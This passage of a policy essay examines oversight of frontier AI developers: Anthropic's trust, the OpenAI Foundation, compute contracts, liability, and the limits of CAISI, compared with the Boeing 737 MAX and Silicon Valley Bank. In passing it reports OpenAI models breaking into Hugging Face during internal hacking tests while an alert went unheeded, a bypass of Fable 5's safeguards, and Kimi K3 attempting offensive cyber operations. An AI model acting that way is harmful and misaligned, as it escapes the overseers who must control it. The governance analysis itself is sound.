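Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use the failsafe when humanity was really at risk, because they would fear public criticism or government action. They think investors would be more likely to use it against trustees who seemed unreasonable. But investors with billions of dollars at stake would be the ones judging whether the risk was real or the trustees were being unreasonable.

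### The trust after the offering

The offering shifted power from investors to the founders. The seven founders hold a single share, which carries 50.1 per cent of general votes, through an entity called Founder LLC. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four can decide. Together they own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, including some options, or a little over 9 per cent of the company at its first-day value. They have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity.

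The trust still elects a majority of the board, and the founders' share now decides who fills the remaining seats. Other shareholders can be outvoted on both. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust still has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. The three steps in the example therefore remain the same.

If thezvi is right that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust, that power has passed to them from the investors. The trust is now better able to resist outside shareholders who want a faster release, but less able to resist the founders if they want one.

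The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because a trust controls its board. This exempts Anthropic from the usual rule that only independent directors may sit on the nominations and governance committee, and Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on it. Anthropic also created a board safety and risk committee, whose two members, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell, come from outside the company. Once most of the founders have left, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow down anyone trying to take over the board.

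The trust has appointed directors, but nobody has reported it removing one or stopping a release.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in its reorganisation. Its first plan, in December 2024, would have reduced the nonprofit to a large shareholder without control. OpenAI abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the two offices. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has owned 26 per cent of the operating company and held the sole right to appoint its directors. Microsoft owns 27 per cent, and other investors and employees own the rest.

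The other shareholders can, with two-thirds of their votes, remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, but the foundation can then appoint anyone it likes to the empty seats.

OpenAI's charter also goes further than Anthropic's by requiring directors, on safety and security, to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even when the model is below the company's risk thresholds. In the example, the committee could stop Monday's release directly if someone told it over the weekend. Neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general have published the committee's full powers.

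The foundation is not fully separate from the company. When Fried and Reiter compared the two boards, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the operating company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The attorneys general require the committee's chair to stay off the operating company's board. They can intervene if the foundation neglects its mission, but Fried and Reiter suspect that they lack the staff or political influence to do it well, and hardly anyone else could sue. In Fortune (2026), Fried wrote that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement before it sells shares to the public.

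| | Anthropic's trust, April 2026 | Anthropic's trust, after the offering | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | Four of seven | A majority | All |
| Direct power over a release | None | None | Its safety committee can halt one |
| Who can override it | A supermajority of stockholders, of unpublished size | In thezvi's reading, founders and employees together | No investor; the attorneys general can intervene |
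| Its share of profits | None | None | 26 per cent |
| Known use against a release | None | None | None |

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its strongest power and dismissed Altman, though not over a particular release. Employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft, Altman came back within days, and all but one of the original directors left the board. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it said it was acting at the government's request.

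### When the guardians make things worse

Fried and Reiter worry that such guardians may harm investors and also defeat their own purpose, whereas critics usually expect them to give in to investors. Their main example is the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board that could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board announced that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli partner. Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value in the fight that followed, and in 2022 it gave the partner what it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel permanently.

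Fried and Reiter put OpenAI's 2023 crisis in the same category, because several of its most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start ventures that could compete with it. They predict that few other companies will copy either arrangement.

Two cases are weak evidence, and the OpenAI case can be read another way. The directors had full legal power and still lost because the staff could move to a richer company within days. On that reading, the directors were already too weak, and a failsafe for investors would have weakened them further.

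Fried and Reiter also argue that guardians at one or two companies do little good, because rivals will take up any project a cautious company abandons. This is a serious point about abilities that any leading developer will soon have, but it is less convincing about accidents. If a safety committee had made OpenAI monitor its internal hacking tests, the break-in at Hugging Face might have ended sooner, or never happened, whatever Google or Meta did. Fan and Nguyen, who examined the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose that corporate law require a board safety committee at every AI start-up, which avoids the problem of rivals.

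### Contracts that make a pause expensive

A developer that has promised to pay for computing power for a decade has a reason to keep selling. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on the company's confidential draft prospectus, put Anthropic's planned spending with six partners at $518 billion or more, with about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

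| Partner | Planned spending, September 2026 draft | Way out for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related leases | $161.2bn | None, short of a default |
| Google | At least $111.1bn | None; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110bn | None; similar terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach |
| xAI | Up to $84.5bn | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
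| AMD | More than $20bn | Not reported |

The first four add up to $413.7 billion, which accounts for the 80 per cent. Anthropic's updated prospectus in November gave a much larger total, $895.4 billion through 2045. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that the published totals combine different kinds of obligation, so the difference does not show how much the commitments grew in two months.

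The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the hardware arrives. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so it would have to more than double to cover those five deals alone.

The Common Dreams piece argues that such commitments discourage any pause, even one that the company's own safety researchers recommend. That is more true of some pauses than others. Anthropic says it has consistently had more customer demand than computing power, and at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If it postponed a training run, it could use the chips this freed to serve customers and might earn more in the short term.

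The contracts affect two other decisions more. Withdrawing a model that customers already pay for cuts revenue immediately, while the bills continue. Going a year or more without a new model could leave Anthropic with too little revenue to make payments it agreed to on the assumption of rapid growth. Common Dreams wants any licence for frontier developers to include a power to pause that no such contract can override. A developer could partly achieve this by negotiating a clause that suspends minimum payments while a safety order is in force, although suppliers would presumably charge for it.

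### Where liability runs out

Lawsuits by victims are supposed to make a company pay for the harm it does, and so make it careful in advance. Limited liability weakens this incentive, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth.

Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $100 billion. If the developer is worth $1.75 trillion, its owners can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is at most $17.5 billion. A release that would earn them $30 billion is then a good bet for them, though society as a whole would be $70 billion worse off on average.

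A weaker company has less to lose. For a developer worth $50 billion, the same risk costs the owners at most $500 million. Heavy fixed payments make this worse. If revenue disappoints, a developer that owes them may have little value left to protect, and a risky release might be its best chance of recovery.

Victims of a catastrophe would collect far less than the company's earlier market value, because that value mostly reflects future profits that investors would no longer expect. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit. That would cover about 1.5 per cent of a $10 trillion loss, and the banks might not lend their part.

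Large pension and index funds have different interests from founders and employees. They own shares in almost every listed company, so a $10 trillion disaster would cost them much more than their holding in one developer is worth. This gives them good reason to prefer caution, but at Anthropic public shareholders together have less than half the votes.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. A company would then pay for part of the catastrophic risk while it still had the money. A court might try this in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, but a judge would have to estimate how bad the break-in could have been, and estimates would vary enormously.

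Insurance could also help, since an insurer that expected to pay claims would inspect the company first. But insurers deal with the more routine risks. The German reinsurer Munich Re has for years covered customers against AI models that perform worse than promised, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for chatbot errors in 2025. Meanwhile, several large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies, and since January 2026 the standard American forms have included optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers have little loss history to price from, and one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

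The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. The higher figure is 0.003 per cent of $10 trillion.

Nuclear power shows how much private cover a government can require. American law makes each reactor operator buy about $500 million of insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which together provide around $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about damage above that amount. A similar scheme for AI would pay for a bad accident and give insurers a reason to inspect developers, but the largest harms would still be hundreds of times larger than the cover.

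### The state as a customer

Governments also buy AI, and a buyer can set terms without passing a law. In the clearest case so far, the buyer wanted fewer restrictions. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Formal notice followed in early March, so press accounts such as Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) date the designation to that month. The laws behind such designations exist mainly to keep sabotaged or hostile technology out of military systems.

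Anthropic's Pentagon contract had a ceiling of $200 million, less than half a per cent of the company's annualised revenue in mid-2026, so losing it would hardly have mattered. The designation was a much stronger means of pressure because it also pushed defence contractors to stop using Claude in their military work.

On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling limits how far officials can punish a supplier for the conditions it sets, but it does not require the Pentagon to buy from that supplier. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within a day of Hegseth's announcement, so the military soon had another supplier.

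The same buying power could support oversight. A government contract could require a developer to report incidents, let examiners see internal tests, or tell the agency before changing the model. These terms would reveal failures that a test of the delivered model would miss. But they would cover only the products the government buys, unless the contract applied them to the whole company.

### Conditions on research grants

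Public research funders have more experience setting safety conditions. The United States has long required universities to review certain federally funded experiments with dangerous pathogens before the work begins. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to add tougher terms to life-science grants and contracts. An institution that violates these terms can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants from the health department for up to five years. Officials can treat a violation by one researcher as a violation by the employer.

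That last term gives the university a reason to supervise every laboratory. An AI funder could copy it by making a grant of computing time depend on the safety practices of the whole institution, including in work that others fund. This would suit universities, start-ups and nonprofits that rely on public money.

Oversight through public research funding would barely affect the largest developers. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic computer science, has a budget of roughly $9 billion a year. Anthropic spent about that much on compute in six months.

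### Whether funders could act as overseers

A funder can restrain a developer if it knows what is going wrong, wants to stop it, and holds money that the developer cannot easily replace. Few funders meet all three conditions.

Suppliers know the most of any funders. Amazon could find the way round Fable 5's safeguards because it has its own AI researchers and sells Claude to its customers, but its non-voting shares gave it no say in the decision to release the model. Lenders know much less because they need to know only whether Anthropic can pay and what the equipment they finance would fetch if it couldn't. This is the position of the banks and the investment firm Blackstone, which are financing a $63 billion lease of Broadcom equipment in a deal much like Apollo's.

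Broadcom's guarantee weakens even that interest. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom makes up the difference between the sale price of the equipment and 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $10 billion, Broadcom would pay $19 billion to bring the lenders' recovery to $29 billion. The lenders would lose $11 billion, compared with $30 billion without the guarantee.

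The best-informed funders also have the most mixed motives. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. A supplier that cut off a rival for safety reasons would be open to the suspicion that its reasons were commercial. It may also have no right to do so. For example, neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases except after a default, so a safety failure would let the lessor cancel only if the contract defined it as a default.

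A leading developer can now replace a funder fairly easily. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February, and its November offering sold about $81 billion of shares to buyers who got almost no control. The company said beforehand that going public could give it more freedom in choosing equipment and funding. A bank that insisted on an outside safety audit would probably lose the business to another.

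Lenders can make it harder for borrowers to find easier terms elsewhere by agreeing on common standards. Under the Equator Principles, which date from 2003, more than a hundred financial institutions apply the same environmental and social standards to large project loans. Lenders could agree on similar terms for AI data centres and chip leases, such as requiring a yearly independent examination and counting a concealed serious incident as a default. This would constrain the developers that borrow most, but it would have less effect on their richest competitors, such as Google and Meta, which could pay for much of their computing from their own profits.

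## How the overseers themselves can fail

Lenders and shareholders rarely have a reason to restrain a developer, so most proposals ultimately rely on public officials to grant licences, read reports and issue orders. These proposals all assume that the officials are competent, informed, independent and under some restraint themselves.

The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 offline is a good test of that assumption. Officials needed the skill to judge how serious Amazon's bypass was, and evidence from someone other than an interested company. They also needed to have nothing to gain from Anthropic's troubles, and some reason to fear the consequences of issuing the order out of dislike. It is doubtful that all four conditions held.

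Developers can train and test a model without involving officials, but model-centred safety still avoids less of the problem than one might expect.

### Competence at CAISI

CAISI, which the administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn of 2026, is the US government's main tester of frontier models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). Anthropic spends $10 million on compute in a little over two hours.

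The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has roughly 100 staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that this is more than three times as many as CAISI has, so CAISI probably has about 30. The think tank IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the government a total of about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 technical employees and leave almost nothing for computing.

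Estimates of what CAISI needs differ widely, partly because they assume different jobs:

| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| $10m | Congress's appropriation for 2026 |
| About $15m | The same, plus a share of a loan from a federal technology fund |
| $20m | A House bill that would write CAISI into law |
| $26m | IFP's estimate for basic tests and standards |
| $27m | The president's request for 2027 |
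| $84m | IFP's estimate for everything that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI |
| Close to $100m | The view of Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the House bill |

More funding would not fully solve CAISI's staffing problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Placing a team of 30 resident examiners at each of five developers would take 150 people, about five times CAISI's whole staff.

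CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as head. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Representative Ro Khanna complained about both departures in a letter to the commerce secretary (Khanna, 2026). In November the director of CAISI's parent institute was still filling in as head.

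CAISI's access to models depends on what developers agree to. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that the Commerce Department announced on 5 May that the three companies would hand over new models before release, and had deleted the announcement by 11 May. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision. No law obliges anyone in the government or the companies to listen to CAISI.

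In early June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the new executive order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Some officials saw the instruction as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more say over testing. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because its reports had warned businesses about security flaws in the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models (Budd (2026)).

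In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. According to UK AISI's summary, the model trails the leading American closed models on cyber skills. But by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported.

There are good reasons to keep some hacking results secret, but a short public assessment could have helped in June. Anthropic said that much weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. CAISI had the skills to confirm or refute that, and a public answer would have been harder for officials to ignore.

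Model-centred safety shares this weakness, because CAISI lacks the money to test models. Developers can test their own models without relying on CAISI's staff, but then they are judging themselves. Better-funded testers also make mistakes. In July, the UK institute gave models internet access without defining how they could use it. Testing methods are also immature. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older tests would check only whether an AI agent had booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake it made in the process.

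### What the regulator did not know about the 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing the 346 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the model in March 2017. Several official inquiries examined how a regulator with decades of experience and strong legal powers had approved it.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. A single faulty sensor could set it off. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, and its office overseeing Boeing had just 47 staff, according to World of Aviation. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

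In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Investigators for the House of Representatives found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this.

The investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) calls this regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Even without bribes, an agency that gets its information from a company, and whose managers hear from that company every week, can end up seeing most questions as the company does.

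Investigations led by both parties reached similar conclusions about what happened after the crashes. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. Intense public attention at the time did not prevent this.

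Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the original certification had complied with the rules. The House investigators replied that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the rules are at fault. Similarly, auditors who check only whether an AI developer followed its own plan could miss that the plan itself is inadequate.

Delegation does not always fail. American airliners became much safer over the two decades before the crashes, while the FAA was relying heavily on manufacturers' staff. But a regulator that delegates must be able to recognise the few questions it should examine itself. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the inspector general doubted that the FAA could reliably do this even after its reforms. CAISI has about 30 people for an industry that releases new models every few months, whereas the FAA had 47 for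 one manufacturer, whose designs change over years.

Officials who oversee AI developers depend on them for information. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so it could not have told anyone sooner. Ten members of Congress from both parties cited this in September when they wrote that the country cannot rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, has said the task force is looking for ways to verify companies' safety claims independently.

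Boeing ran a test that revealed the danger in the 737 MAX, but the result stayed inside the company, so better tests alone would not have fixed the problem. Model-centred safety has the same weakness whenever the developer decides who sees the results.

### Silicon Valley Bank and its 31 open warnings

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of information but were slow to use it. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

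The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank together with the state of California, published a review of its own conduct seven weeks after the bank failed. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings at the time of its failure, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had criticised its management of cash and risk since 2021. They were planning to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank collapsed before they finished.

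The review blamed the bank's managers first, then its supervisors, who had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew and had not made it fix the problems they did find. It also criticised the Federal Reserve's leadership. After Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018, policy changes had encouraged supervisors to be less assertive, and staff felt they had to gather more evidence before acting.

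ARI's plan for resident examiners follows the Federal Reserve's model, so the Fed's trouble supervising Silicon Valley Bank is relevant to AI. Part of the trouble was the bank's growth. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and supervisors were always catching up with a larger and more complicated bank. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than the bank's assets did.

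One remedy is to attach a consequence to every serious finding, so that supervisors have a reason not to delay. Suppose an examiner finds that a developer's monitors do not cover its internal hacking tests. If the developer did not fix this within 30 days, it would have to stop the tests unless a named official signed a written exemption. Examiners might then hesitate to record serious findings because of the consequences, so the rule would need several grades of seriousness. The FRONTIER Act has no rule this strong.

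A developer's own warnings can go unheeded in the same way, as the alert at OpenAI did before the break-in at Hugging Face. An alarming evaluation score, like a bank examiner's warning, can be ignored unless somebody is required to act on it.

### Chip licences at the Commerce Department

The evidence about the Commerce Department's handling of chip licences is newer and much less settled than the evidence about Boeing, where House and Senate investigators had the company's internal records. The department approved the sale of advanced chips to Chinese buyers after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Lau and colleagues, found that some of the approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military.

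The Times also looked at the department's smuggling investigation into Megaspeed. Agents had worked on it for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the department then passed the case to the Justice Department. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

None of this proves capture. The Justice Department is the right place for a suspected crime, a Commerce spokesman said his department had followed proper procedure, and the House inquiry has not reported. But Commerce would struggle to rebut the suspicion because it has not published its reasons for approving each buyer.

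It also has two missions that can conflict. Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth, and for that reason some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. A move might help, but Boeing's case suggests it would not be enough. Congress removed the duty to promote aviation from the FAA's mission in 1996, two decades before the agency certified the MAX.

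An overseer also needs independence from politicians. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters think the move would give the testers more influence and perhaps more money, which is plausible given that they were largely ignored in June. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry or the president.

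Model-centred safety partly avoids this problem. People outside the government can't check a licensing decision that officials made on secret evidence, but they can rerun a public test on a public model, so an official who misreported the result would risk exposure. Model-centred safety loses this advantage when the tests are classified, as the hacking benchmark under the June executive order is.

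### Permission as leverage

A competent and independent official could still use oversight for the wrong purpose. Whoever can withhold permission or computing power can favour allies and punish critics. Turner Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made this argument a month before the executive order. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, takes China as the example:

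1. In 2022 China required internet platforms to register their algorithms.
2. In 2023 it required security assessments for generative AI that the public can use.
3. Regulators then began to withhold approval until a model's answers reflected "core socialist values", which turned registration into a licence.

Loesel expects the same drift in Washington. One administration might ask a developer to show that its model won't help build a cyber weapon, and a later one might ask why the model's answers contradict federal policy.

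China is a weak precedent for this, because its government censored the press and the internet long before it began registering algorithms. Events in the United States support Loesel better. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk stood for six months before a court ruled that it was unlawful retaliation. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) observed in June that without clear rules, companies had to navigate "personalities and broader politics as much as policy".

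Loesel proposes keeping testing voluntary and leaving it to CAISI. But OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 was also voluntary, and officials still decided who got the model despite the lack of a statute.

Model-centred safety is more open to political censorship than oversight of organisations, at least when the state runs it. China's reviewers judge what a model says, and anyone who tests a model's answers can check for political loyalty as easily as for help with weapons. An inspector who checks whether a test environment is sealed, or whether anyone reads the alerts, learns nothing about the model's opinions and has much less opportunity to censor them.

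### Large firms and concentrated power

Loesel is mainly concerned with what officials might demand. A related objection is that rules would leave fewer companies in the industry, because large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. A cost of $10 million a year would be about 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in mid-2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Some small firms would give up or sell themselves to a larger one. The government could then control the most capable AI in the country by influencing only a few companies, which would make it easier for a president to use that AI against opponents.

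The secret release framework, which few companies besides the largest have read, gives this argument some support. In November the administration declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Restricting open-weight models could also leave much of the world dependent on a few foreign clouds. Gomes cites research which found that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with the processors that AI needs, and that China and the United States host almost half of all such regions. Gomes also cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that staff were using AI tools their organisation had banned.

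Supporters of oversight offer four main replies, and each answers only part of the objection.

Published criteria make favouritism easier to spot, since outsiders can compare a decision with the rule. This works only if the criteria are specific, because an official can justify almost any decision with a phrase like "severe risk".

Courts can undo an abuse, but slowly, and a six-month wait is long for a company whose product goes out of date sooner than that. Requiring the government to justify its order to a judge by a deadline, as in ARI's blueprint, would help more than a right to sue afterwards.

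High thresholds largely address the worry that oversight will burden small firms. A start-up below the state laws' thresholds has almost no duties, while its largest competitors pay for audits and reports. But high thresholds do nothing to prevent political control of the few companies above them.

Multilateral authorisation would require several governments or institutions to agree before anyone could use a strong power, such as switching off chips. If each of five governments had a 10 per cent chance of wanting to abuse the power and any one of them could act alone, the chance of abuse would be 41 per cent. Requiring three to agree would reduce it to below 1 per cent if their motives were independent. Allied governments often share motives, so the real reduction would be smaller. The requirement would also slow a justified emergency order, and the technology for it is among the least developed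 of the hardware controls.

The objection also leaves out that power would be concentrated even without oversight. Five American developers already have most of the compute for frontier AI, and at Anthropic four founders can decide how to cast half of the votes. Oversight adds a second centre of power that can check the first, and the danger is greatest if the two act together. Model-centred safety does not solve the problem of concentrated power, because a model that reliably follows its developer's instructions gives more power to whoever controls the developer.

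### Competition between states

The most common political argument against oversight is that it would give China the lead. Its proponents say that if American developers slow down, Chinese developers will not, and the most capable models will come from companies that American regulators cannot reach. Kupor said in October that "there is no magical kill switch somewhere" that would stop adversaries from advancing.

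How much a rule slows a developer depends on the kind of rule. Khanna put China's lag at perhaps three to six months. Suppose the American lead is 120 days and every American model waits 30 days for a review before release, while training continues. The lead in released models falls to 90 days and stays there, because each release is delayed by the same amount. If a developer instead trains three models a year, one after another, and must wait 30 days for permission before each run, the delays add up to 90 days a year and the lead would be gone in 16 months. A rule that requires companies to keep logs or seal their test environments would hardly delay them.

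Unpredictable oversight can also damage competitiveness. Five Democratic senators told the administration in August that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave customers a reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They wanted clear rules in a statute, so concern about China can be a reason for legislation as well as against it.

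The argument also assumes that the rival will never agree to slow down. Many people in the industry want governments to find out whether it would. More than 1,100 employees of technology companies and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a letter urging the US government to back international work on tools for managing the pace of AI development (Reuters, *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*). In September the heads of four leading developers backed a slower pace, but Trump dismissed the idea.

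These calls deserve some scepticism, because companies in the lead would gain from an agreement that froze everyone's position, and the Associated Press notes that it is unclear how much oversight they would accept. Still, what they are asking for would bind them as well as their rivals, unlike the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February.

Governments have so far put little in writing. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America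 reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Britain's plan is broader but is also only a proposal. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

The written commitments that exist are narrower. Stan notes that Europe ratified a treaty in May. This is probably the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which concerns human rights and democracy and lets governments exempt national security. CAISI and the UK institute have a memorandum on sharing research and tests, which made their joint assessment of Kimi K3 easier. The White House accord is only morally binding on six American companies and does not bind China.

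Under an agreement to slow down, each country would need to check the other through inspectors, chip records or hardware that counts operations. Model-centred safety has an advantage here, because a method for training a model to behave well can be published, and a Chinese developer can adopt it without a treaty. But the developer will adopt only the methods that suit it. The joint assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations, although its developer had access to years of published work on training models to refuse.
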